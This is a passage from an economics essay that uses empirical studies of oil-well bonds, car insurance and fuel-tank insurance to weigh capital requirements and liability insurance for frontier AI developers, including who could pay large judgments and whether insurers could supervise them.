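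| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the exit rate by about 5 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10%. His other specifications give estimates of 4.5 to 6.6 points, and a comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives 7.5. The smallest operators were already leaving faster in 2001, perhaps because they expected the law. Exit rates after 2002 were lower than before, so some of those who left may have done so only a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have.

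The theory predicts this exclusion, which affected almost only small firms. Whether it was a loss depends on what happened to their wells.

New operators took over many of the wells. Among the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6% of leases (the sites where they had the right to drill) changed hands in the year of the reform, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. For their high-quality leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the transfers happened in the month when an operator had to renew its licence or in the two months before. Leases run by the largest operators changed hands no more often than usual.

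In Shavell's model, when the state bars someone from an activity, the gains from it are lost. But when an oil producer cannot afford a bond and loses the business, another firm can pump the productive wells, so society still gets most of the oil. Exclusion therefore sacrifices less of the gain when owners can sell the activity to someone else than when they cannot, as with driving to work.

The smallest four-fifths of operators produced about 5% less once they had bonds. In other years, renewing a licence made no measurable difference to output. Most of the lost output was replaced by larger firms with better environmental records. The rest was expensive to produce, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. If he is right, the law also improved decisions about whether to take part, but his evidence for this is weaker than his evidence on exit, because he would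 need to know the environmental damage from each well.

### What happened to pollution

Before the requirement, operators leaving the industry abandoned about 8 wells for every 100 leases they ran, compared with about 2.5 afterwards. The total number of wells they abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

Violations of the state's water-protection rules also fell, by a little under a quarter, and the American Economic Association notes that large operators' violations hardly changed. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs in use, or by 51% when Boomhower uses Louisiana as a comparison.

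These are large effects for a modest requirement, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from operators taking more care. The operators with the worst environmental records left, which would have reduced violations even if the others had changed nothing. The figures for abandoned wells have a similar problem. The "before" group includes the operators who quit in 2002 instead of getting a bond, and they may have been the most likely to abandon their wells. If so, the operators who left later would look more responsible by comparison.

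Boomhower also counts violations and blowouts from June 2001, nine months before the first operator needed a bond. Operators may have improved early because they knew that bond issuers would look at their records, but the improvement could also have another cause. Boomhower found that the other rules the commission changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, which makes them a less likely cause. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so nobody can tell from his data whether the small firms caused the fall in blowouts.

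The price of the bonds is another complication, because the theory assumes a fair premium. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to repeal parts of the law said that many small producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price, and that bonds had become even more expensive since September 11, 2001. These supporters were arguing on behalf of people who wanted cheaper rules. But if they were right, some operators left because bonds were overpriced, and not because their wells were too risky to be worth running.

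The requirement also covers only a small fraction of the possible harm. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that plugging and cleaning up the wells in Texas could cost $37.9 billion and that the state holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of that amount. Texas has more than 159,000 inactive wells and a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

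That is consistent with Boomhower, who measured what operators did in the years around the reform. A small bond was enough to push out firms that could barely afford it, but it gives the remaining firms little reason to plug an old well before they have to. An operator can postpone the expense by keeping the well in production at a very low rate. Commission Shift, a nonprofit, complained in 2022 of companies that might indefinitely produce "a teaspoon of crude" to avoid paying for the clean-up. Such a well is not yet an orphan, so a count of abandoned wells would not include it.

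### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Unlike a bond issuer, who can look up an oil producer's violations, a car insurer does not see most of what a driver does. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used the spread of compulsory car insurance to test whether insurance makes drivers less careful. Massachusetts introduced the first American mandate in 1927. By 1975, 22 states had one, and by 1997, 45 did.

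Cohen and Dehejia studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Many states introduced compulsory insurance together with no-fault rules, under which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and the law limits lawsuits between drivers. To separate the two, they looked at the effect of compulsory insurance only in states and years without no-fault rules.

In a working paper of the same title, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found that compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. In states that also checked for insurance when people registered their cars, the share fell by a further 1.7 points. So most of the people who drove without insurance kept doing so after it became illegal.

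The effect of the mandate on deaths is much less clear. In the basic comparison, deaths fell slightly after a state adopted a mandate, but in the four years around adoption they rose slightly, and neither change was statistically significant. When Cohen and Dehejia counted enforcement measures separately, the mandate was associated with more deaths and the enforcement measures with fewer.

They expected something like this, because a mandate's overall effect on deaths combines opposite effects on two groups of drivers. Those who buy insurance because of the law have less to lose from a crash, so they may become careless. Drivers who stay uninsured are now breaking the law, which gives them a new reason to avoid accidents that would draw police attention.

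To isolate the first group, Cohen and Dehejia used only the variation in uninsured drivers that came from changes in the law, a method known as instrumental variables. Comparing deaths with the share of uninsured drivers across states would not work, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%.

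This is the best-known evidence that liability insurance can increase traffic deaths, and Shavell's model predicts an effect in this direction when insurers cannot observe how carefully people drive. The size of the effect is harder to believe. If 1% of drivers drive like everyone else, they account for about 1% of deaths, so they would have to become three times as dangerous to add another 2%. Uninsured drivers are probably worse than average, as Cohen and Dehejia suggest, but even a group four times as dangerous as other drivers would have to become 50% more dangerous because it had bought insurance.

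The theory also gives little reason to expect such a large response from people who own very little, because liability for a fatal crash would still take whatever they had left after paying the premium. If a driver with $10,000 pays $500 for a policy that covers a small part of the damages, the financial motive to be careful weakens by only 5%. It would weaken much more if victims usually settled for the policy limit and left the driver's own money alone. In either case, drivers would still have reason to be careful because they could be hurt themselves.

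Cohen and Dehejia's estimate also calls for caution on technical grounds. In the simplest version of their method, the estimate is the law's effect on deaths divided by its effect on the share of uninsured drivers. A mandate reduces both in their basic comparison, so the division should give a positive number, which would mean that insurance saves lives, but their estimate is negative. The two calculations may cover different years, because figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976, and adding enforcement measures also changes the result. Even so, a finding that depends this much on the choice of years and controls does not give a reliable exact number.

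*On the Road Again*, a later study of American states between 1982 and 2006, found that traffic deaths tended to rise when states raised the minimum insurance drivers must carry. This is consistent with the earlier evidence but does not establish the size of the effect. It also fits the prediction that a higher insurance requirement reduces care when insurers cannot observe it, although states that raise their minimums may differ from the others in other ways.

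Cohen and Dehejia also found that no-fault rules raised road deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if they applied across the United States. Some earlier studies had found more deaths, one had found fewer and others had found no clear effect. Cohen and Dehejia think those studies went wrong by not separating the effect of no-fault from that of the insurance mandates that came with it. Their result concerns the removal of liability rather than insurance itself, but it suggests that at least some drivers respond to what an accident would cost them.

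These findings do not show that compulsory car insurance is a mistake. Cohen and Dehejia stress that it spreads risk and gets more victims paid, but they also note that victims might not be better off overall, since policies often cover only part of the loss and there may be more accidents. Their data do not show who gave up driving because of the cost of a policy, so we cannot tell from them whether mandates improved people's decisions about whether to drive.

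### Fuel tanks and premiums that reflect the risk

The risk of a leak from an underground fuel tank is very easy to assess, because the main danger is rust and the tank's age, material and number of walls are simple to establish. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules requiring owners of such tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. They could buy at least $1 million of private coverage or join a state fund that offered the same protection.

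Private coverage was expensive and hard to find in the 1980s, and station owners protested. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded by setting up state funds in 1988 and 1989. A station typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required station owners to have private insurance from July 1995.

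Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Private insurers' prices varied widely by tank. One insurer's list ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station that had already had a leak paid 10% to 20% more. Some insurers would not cover old bare-steel tanks.

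Such prices can affect how soon an owner replaces a tank. An owner on this price list with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save almost $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing a $100,000 project a year earlier costs the owner about $2,700, so the owner would save money by replacing the tanks now. Under a state fund, the owner would pay the same fee either way and would do better to wait.

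The next table gives the number of leaks reported each year per 100 facilities. The totals include facilities that had already closed, which rarely have leaks.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

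Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. The difference equals 23% of Michigan's original rate, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. Yin and colleagues estimate that this saved roughly $400 million, based on an average clean-up cost of $125,000.

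Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, though, so its leak rate had more room to fall. If the rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 facilities. The actual rate of 2.56 is lower by less than 1 per 100, which means about 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years rather than 3,200 fewer, still a substantial benefit.

Yin and colleagues doubt that Michigan's owners just stopped reporting leaks, even though a report could now raise their premiums. The penalty for hiding a suspected leak is $11,000 a day, and an owner who hides one may also lose the insurance that would have paid for it. Inspectors test the ground when an owner removes a tank, and buyers test it before they take over a station.

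Michigan improved more than Illinois, and about half of the difference came from stations that stayed open throughout. Those in Michigan reduced the number of tanks they used by 16%, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. The number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady at the Michigan stations and rose by 31% in Illinois. This is good evidence for the prediction that insurance encourages care when the premium depends on the level of care.

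The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The share of facilities in operation fell about as much in Michigan (from 90% to 34%) as in Illinois (from 88% to 31%). But the stations that closed in Michigan were leakier, and Yin and colleagues think higher premiums were part of the reason. The evidence is not strong enough to credit insurance with all of this.

Even before 1995, the Michigan stations that later closed had leaked about 1.7 times as often as their counterparts in Illinois, and the ratio barely changed afterwards. The premiums may, however, have sped up the closures. Illinois lost a large batch of stations only in 1999, after the federal deadline had passed, and by then most of Michigan's had closed or upgraded.

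Whether a requirement drives firms out of business depends on what the coverage costs relative to the business, as it does in Shavell's model. In Texas, a bond requirement drove out a large share of the smallest operators. In Michigan, a switch to private insurance cost a typical petrol station $1,000 to $3,000 a year but did not raise the overall number of closures, because the cost was small relative to a working station's margins.

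Although the study covers a large number of tanks, only one state changed its policy, so other events in Michigan around 1995 could have affected the result. Installation dates are also missing for more than half of the tanks in Illinois and Indiana. The state funds rarely enforced their own conditions, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that owners and legislators tended to see payment for clean-ups as an entitlement. Part of Michigan's improvement may therefore have come from stricter enforcement instead of better prices. Yin and colleagues asked for replications in the nine other states that later closed their funds to new claims, starting with Wisconsin in 1996 and Texas in 1998.

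Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) make the broader case for this kind of insurance in a companion article, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*. They argue that fines after a leak do not work on small firms, which can escape them through bankruptcy, and that firms may ignore orders to take precautions. A premium avoids the first problem because the owner pays it before a leak occurs.

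### Why the car and fuel-tank results can both be right

Compulsory insurance seems to have made some drivers more dangerous, while private insurance seems to have made fuel tanks safer. The obvious explanation is that insurers can observe some precautions but not others. An owner who replaces a steel tank gets a lower premium the same year, but a driver who slows down at a junction does not, because the insurer never finds out.

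The two studies also have different starting points. The drivers in Cohen and Dehejia's estimate went from having no insurance to having some, so an accident would now cost them less. The Michigan stations had full coverage all along, and only its price changed. Before 1995 they paid a flat fee for high coverage, which in theory is the worst kind of insurance for care. Private insurers improved on that, but Yin and colleagues did not observe any uninsured stations, so their results don't show whether the stations became more careful than they would have been with no insurance.

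A car insurer that could measure driving might therefore get results more like Michigan's, and a tank insurer that charged everyone the same might do no better than a state fund. Michigan's private insurers rewarded owners for new tanks, but leaks also depend on daily maintenance, such as pressure tests and careful stock checks, which is harder for an insurer to verify. Some insurers responded by giving owners an incentive to hire particular maintenance companies.

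None of these studies compares a minimum asset requirement with compulsory insurance for the same activity. Cohen and Dehejia compare a mandate with no mandate, and Yin and colleagues compare two kinds of insurance. Boomhower comes closest to testing an asset requirement, because bond issuers consider an operator's assets, but they also consider its safety record. A small firm that left the Texas oil industry may have been too poor or too careless to get a bond, and the exit figures do not show which.

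The fuel-tank rules could in principle have provided a direct test of asset requirements against insurance requirements, because large petroleum companies could go without insurance if they passed strict financial tests. Where a state fund existed, however, companies rarely used the financial tests because the fund was so cheap. A comparison would also have to account for the large differences between the companies rich enough to pass and the single-station owners who had to insure.

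## Whether frontier AI developers could pay, and what a capital requirement would do

Frontier AI developers range from some of the richest companies in the world to start-ups that earn a few million dollars a year. This gap in wealth is at least as wide as the one between an oil company and the owner of a single petrol station.

### A $20 billion test

In December 2025 Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked whether each developer could pay a sudden judgment of $20 billion. That is roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be worth a few billion dollars, and Trout doubts that any company's policies add up to more than $20 billion.

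Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Trout thought a $20 billion judgment would probably bankrupt the start-ups Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money. OpenAI might also have raised it, unless its investors panicked and tried to sell. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $2 billion, Cohere $100 million and Mistral $30 million, and none made a profit. Most of what they owned was software, reputation and the skills of their staff. Creditors cannot sell employees, and Californian law lets employees leave for a competitor.

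Elon Musk's company xAI looked safer to Trout because Musk was worth about $374 billion and xAI ran a large supercomputer. The supercomputer's chips were worth about $4 billion, if xAI owned them. Musk's fortune is weak protection for victims, though, because limited liability keeps it out of their reach unless he chooses to put more into the company.

Trout had previously argued that inability to pay was the industry's main distortion, and was surprised to conclude that it is not. Most of the leading companies own far more than $20 billion, and other pressures on them seem at least as strong. They are racing for market share, rivals can copy much of their safety research for free, and Trout thinks many of their founders are overconfident.

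### The same companies in late 2026

Anthropic now passes the test on cash alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

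Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* puts revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. It also reports a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, but most of that is an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar items. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively shares, so they should not compete with victims' claims.

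Anthropic's stock market listing in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of this may have gone to existing shareholders, who could also sell shares in the listing and keep the proceeds, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

OpenAI filed for its own listing confidentially, so outsiders know less about its finances. Investors valued it at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), nearly three times the figure Trout used. In June it had no debt, so no lender would be paid before victims. But it was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment (Dina, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, 2026), so creditors would find few physical assets to sell.

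OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A $20 billion judgment would be about as large as that $21 billion shortfall. A company whose investors have covered such shortfalls before could probably raise the money again, unless the accident had made them unwilling to invest.

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026, so it should pass as well. The smaller developers probably still fail. In mid-2025 Mistral was worth about $6 billion and Imbue, which had revenue of less than $10 million, about $1 billion. Either would need to have grown at something like Anthropic's speed to survive a $20 billion judgment.

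### Market value and what victims could collect

Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). A report that morning put its value at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The share price fell only 13% in between, from $111.50 to $97, so the two figures probably count different numbers of shares.

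Victims could not collect either amount. A company's market value is mostly an estimate of its future profits, and an accident large enough to produce a huge judgment would probably drive away customers and bring new restrictions. The share price would then collapse when the company needed to sell shares. Its models might be hard to sell if they had caused the harm, and its chips would lose value if demand for AI fell.

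Cash is more reliable, but other creditors have claims on it. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, and $70 billion of that is due before September 2027. Williams warns that the company could struggle to meet these commitments if its growth slows, so the cash might be gone before an accident.

In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Suppose a developer has $130 billion in cash and owes its victims $300 billion, while its suppliers of computing time claim $350 billion for broken contracts. Each creditor receives 20 cents on the dollar, so the victims collect $60 billion. The suppliers could reduce their claims by reselling the computing time, though less easily if the accident had damaged the whole industry.

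### Harms beyond any company's means

Weil (2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*) and Friedman (2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*) consider much larger disasters than Trout's test covers. Both cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and both think an AI-enabled catastrophe could be worse. Friedman also mentions Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage.

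Anthropic's $131 billion would cover Trout's judgment more than six times and would just cover a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's. It would cover less than 1% of $16 trillion, and the company's market value would cover about 8%. Weil concludes that any part of a judgment above what a company would fetch in liquidation adds no deterrence. He would therefore require developers to carry insurance, while Friedman would make them jointly liable for the excess.

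Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). It also warns that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

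Trout would not dispute any of this. The $20 billion figure comes from what insurers can cover, so the test measures how much insurance could add to a developer's own means. It would add very little for a company with $131 billion. But the test does not show that inability to pay is a minor problem, because that depends on how much of the expected harm comes from disasters that no company could pay for.

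Harm that a developer couldn't pay for could easily make up most of the expected harm. A 1% annual risk of $20 billion in harm gives an expected harm of $200 million a year. An annual risk of only 0.01% of a $16 trillion disaster gives $1.6 billion a year, and a company with $131 billion would expect to pay $13 million of that. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so it seems too early to say Trout has settled the matter.

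### A capital rule in numbers

If a developer with $30 billion in recoverable assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm, the expected harm is $3 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $300 million a year.

If a team cut the risk to 0.9% by keeping the developer's models better contained, its work would be worth $300 million a year to society but only $30 million to the developer. The developer would therefore refuse to pay $50 million a year for the team.

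A minimum asset requirement of $30 billion changes nothing, because the developer already has $30 billion. A requirement of $100 billion forces the developer to close unless its owners add $70 billion. If they add it, the developer's incentives improve as follows.

| Recoverable assets | Money the owners must add | Expected liability per year | Value of the precaution to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
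| $30 billion | None | $300 million | $30 million |
| $100 billion | $70 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $300 billion | $270 billion | $3 billion | $300 million |

With $100 billion at stake, the developer hires the $50 million team. It would still refuse a $200 million precaution with the same effect, although society would gain from it.

The extra $70 billion has to stay in safe assets that victims can reach. If keeping it there costs 0.5% a year, the rule costs $350 million and has to cut the annual risk by about 0.12 percentage points to be worthwhile, unless it also stops developers who should not be operating. If it costs 3%, the rule costs $2.1 billion and has to remove 70% of the risk. (The owners would also expect to pay victims another $700 million a year, but that is harm the developer already causes, so it is not a new cost to society.)

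It is hard to say which figure is closer. Money in government bonds still earns interest, and owners who want more risk can take it in their other investments, so in theory the cost could be small. In practice, raising capital is expensive, and AI developers have other urgent uses for it. The $70 billion in the example is as much as Anthropic has to pay its suppliers before September 2027, and nearly as much as the largest share sale in history raised.

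Easterbrook and Fischel's objection to required capital also applies here. Five such developers would have to hold a combined $500 billion against expected harm of $15 billion a year.

### Would company heads behave differently?

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. Trout takes this as a sign that much besides inability to pay influences their behavior.

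But in Shavell's model, the answer is the same for any company that already has the money. If Anthropic set aside $80 billion of its $131 billion, it would have as much to lose as before. A fairer question would be about a company with $1 billion whose owners had to add $79 billion, and Trout's intuition seems much less secure in that case.

Trout's better objection is that the model counts only current assets and ignores the future profits a company loses in bankruptcy. Suppose the developer with $30 billion also has a business worth $200 billion that a catastrophe would destroy. Victims could not collect that $200 billion, but the owners would lose it, so the precaution is worth $230 million to them instead of $30 million. A developer worth more than the harm it could cause may therefore have a strong financial reason to be careful, even if its victims would go mostly unpaid. That reason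 disappears if investors lose faith in the company before any accident, and it is far too weak for harm of $16 trillion.

A valuable business also makes delay expensive. Suppose the precaution delays a new model and the developer loses 1% of its $200 billion business to competitors, costing its owners $2 billion. Society loses far less, because much of this is a gain for the competitors, but the owners will compare the full $2 billion with a benefit of $230 million and release the model without the precaution. Even if they could pay for all $300 billion of harm and also stood to lose the business, the precaution would be worth at most $500 million to them, so no capital rule would change their decision.

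There is some evidence that company heads think this way. Friedman quotes Musk, who held back on AI and humanoid robots because he feared making *Terminator* real, then decided that they were coming anyway and that he would "rather be a participant". Anthropic has more cash than the $80 billion in Trout's question, yet EconoTimes reports that it warns investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. This supports Trout, but it does not show how Anthropic would behave if it had less to lose.

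Financial incentives may also matter less at a company like Anthropic. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share with no claim on profits, and the law requires the company to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' returns. The founders could use that control to be more careful than a profit-seeking owner, or to take risks for a mission.

A capital requirement should have more effect on precautions that cost money but don't take time, such as better security against theft of a model. Many of these precautions also prevent smaller accidents, which a developer would have to pay for in full. Weil thinks the precautions against catastrophes and those against smaller accidents largely overlap. If so, developers have more reason to guard against catastrophes than the example suggests, with or without a capital requirement.

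### Whom a capital rule would exclude

A $20 billion requirement would probably bar Mistral, Cohere and Imbue and admit all the leading companies. Who could meet a higher requirement would depend on what the regulator counted. If the regulator counted only cash, Anthropic would have passed more easily in June than Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, although those three have long been highly profitable and own data centres that creditors could sell. If it counted market value, Anthropic would have more than ten times the amount needed to meet a $100 billion requirement, but that value depends on profits that an accident could wipe out.

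Excluding the poorest makes sense in Shavell's model because everyone can cause the same harm and the poorest take the least care. AI developers probably differ in the harm they can cause, since a company that spends more on training can usually build a more capable, and so more dangerous, model. A small developer with $5 billion whose models could do at most $10 billion of harm can pay for half of it, while a company with $131 billion whose models could do $16 trillion of harm can pay for less than 1%. Yet a flat requirement of $20 billion would bar the small developer and admit the large one. A requirement that rose with the possible harm would avoid this, if the regulator could estimate the harm.

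Developers of open-weight models are harder to judge. They publish the trained model for anyone to run or modify. They cannot recall a dangerous model after release, and users can remove its safeguards, so even a small company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. But users get the model free or cheaply, so the developer earns only a fraction of what the model is worth to society. Shavell's formula counts only the participant's own gain and would therefore understate both an open-weight model's value to society and the loss from barring its developer.

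When Texas oil producers closed because they could not afford a bond, larger firms with better records took over many of their wells. Larger AI developers could likewise hire the staff of an excluded start-up. Friedman worries that a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could end up with less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors. A national capital rule carries a similar risk because it would not bind developers abroad. The Straits Times lists cheaper models, many of them Chinese, among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth, and some customers of an excluded American start-up would presumably switch to such models.

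Excluding small developers might ease the race that Trout worries about, but probably not by much, because the companies setting its pace would meet the requirement.

### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also arrange for outside investors to set the money aside. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes doing this with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors pay into a separate legal entity, which holds their money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly fee. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors lose that amount.

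This solves one problem with a capital requirement, because the developer's owners cannot take the money out and its suppliers should have no claim on it. But it is expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and, because the risk is so uncertain, would want four to six times that amount on top. The yearly fee would then be 10% to 14% of the money set aside.

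If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, their premiums would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is less than 2% of the harm in the $300 billion example.

The fee could still encourage care. AI Frontiers proposes tying it to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Its formula would lower the fee by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for a precaution that cut the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points. On $5 billion of cover, the developer would save $25 million to $35 million a year, about as much as the precaution was worth to it when it had $30 billion of its own to lose. The saving is large because investors charge several times the expected loss. But the developer gets it only if the index reflects the precaution, and the methods for such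 an index are still immature.

If the bonds pay out only after a court decision, victims may wait years. If they pay out once industry-wide losses exceed a set level, victims get money sooner, but a developer's own care has less effect on whether the bonds pay out.

Investors may also dislike losing money on the bonds just as AI shares are falling. AI Frontiers suggests that they could hedge by betting against technology shares, and that weak demand for the bonds would indicate a higher risk than developers or regulators assume. Weak demand could equally mean that investors already own too many AI shares to want more exposure to an AI disaster.

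Nobody seems to have proposed a minimum capital requirement for AI developers. The closest idea is AI Frontiers' suggestion that regulators could require a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of a developer's licence. This could also exclude small developers. Cover of $500 million would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, which is more than Mistral's annualised revenue in mid-2025.

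## Whether insurers could supervise frontier AI developers

In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance always beats the best asset requirement when insurers can see how careful their customers are, but it may do worse when they cannot. The choice for frontier AI developers therefore depends largely on how much an insurer could learn about a company's safeguards. No insurer seems to have tried to assess safeguards against catastrophic AI risks, so both sides of the debate argue mostly from experience in other industries.

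### What Weil would have insurers look at

In July 2026 Weil proposed that developers carry liability insurance and that the insurers act as private safety inspectors. The insurers would judge which AI models are safe, so the government would not have to. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent.

Weil was arguing against a rival plan, in which developers hire licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. These auditors would have a reason to be lenient because developers would choose and pay them. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies that competed for business from bond issuers before the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, an insurer that approves an unsafe developer has to pay the claims. In 1894, fire insurers backed the testing laboratory now called UL because they lost money when buildings burned and needed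 honest assessments of electrical equipment.

An insurer would base its premium on what it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. It would charge more when it had little evidence, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to inspect. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. The insurer would reassess the premium if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights, or found capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

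Some of these signs, such as training compute and deployment, are like a car's mileage in that they indicate how dangerous the activity is more than how careful the developer is. A premium based on them might discourage reckless expansion, but it would not reward a developer for guarding its models better. Safety tests are a better measure of care, though a good result does not prove that staff follow the security rules. An insurer would have to inspect the company to check that. Weil expects insurers to keep monitoring their customers and to make cover conditional on fixing problems.

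Weil limits the proposal to the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital could pay for. Insurers, like developers, could not pay for the very worst disasters, so they have little reason to include that risk in their prices. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks.

### What $20 billion of cover would do

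The developer in the earlier example has $30 billion in recoverable assets and a 1% annual risk of causing $300 billion of harm. A safety team costing $50 million a year would cut the risk to 0.9%, which would reduce expected losses by $300 million a year for society but only $30 million for the developer. Suppose the law makes the developer buy $20 billion of cover at a fair premium of $200 million a year.

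If the insurer can see the team's work, it lowers the premium by $20 million. The developer also still has almost $30 billion of its own to lose, so the team is worth about $50 million to the developer, roughly what the team costs. That is an improvement, but still only a sixth of the team's benefit to society.

If the insurer cannot see the team's work, the premium stays the same. After paying it, the developer still has $29.8 billion to lose, and the team is worth $29.8 million to the developer. The policy hardly weakens the developer's motive, because it would lose everything in a disaster of this size with or without insurance.

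If a smaller accident would cause $10 billion of harm, however, an uninsured developer would pay for all of it, so a team that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer. With the policy, the insurer pays instead, and the team is worth nothing to the developer if the insurer cannot see the team's work.

The next table shows how much the team is worth to the developer each year for three sizes of accident. In each case, the team cuts the risk of the accident from 1% to 0.9%. The last column is for a policy that pays only for harm above $30 billion.

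| Harm | Value to society | No insurance | $20 billion of cover, care seen | $20 billion of cover, care unseen | Cover above $30 billion only, care unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |
| $40 billion | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million | $20 million | $29.9 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $30 million | About $50 million | $29.8 million | $29.8 million |

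The moral hazard objection therefore mainly concerns accidents that the developer and its insurer could together pay for, those causing up to about $50 billion of harm. It is strongest below $20 billion, where the policy covers everything. For much larger disasters, insurance does little to weaken the developer's precautions even if the insurer can't observe them, but it also improves them only modestly if the insurer can observe them fully.

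A policy that paid only after the developer's own assets ran out would avoid most of the problem. The developer would keep its full motive to prevent accidents it could pay for, and the victims of a larger disaster could collect another $20 billion. Gómez made the same argument about drivers. The reward for observed care in the $300 billion case would still be about $50 million.

The insurer under such a policy would receive no claims until a disaster, so it could not learn from the developer's accident record and would depend entirely on inspections. It would also have to make sure that the developer still had the $30 billion. A developer that had paid its cash out to shareholders would have little to lose from accidents too small to trigger the policy, and the victims of those accidents might collect nothing. The policy would therefore need to come with something like a capital requirement.

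### Trout's two mandates

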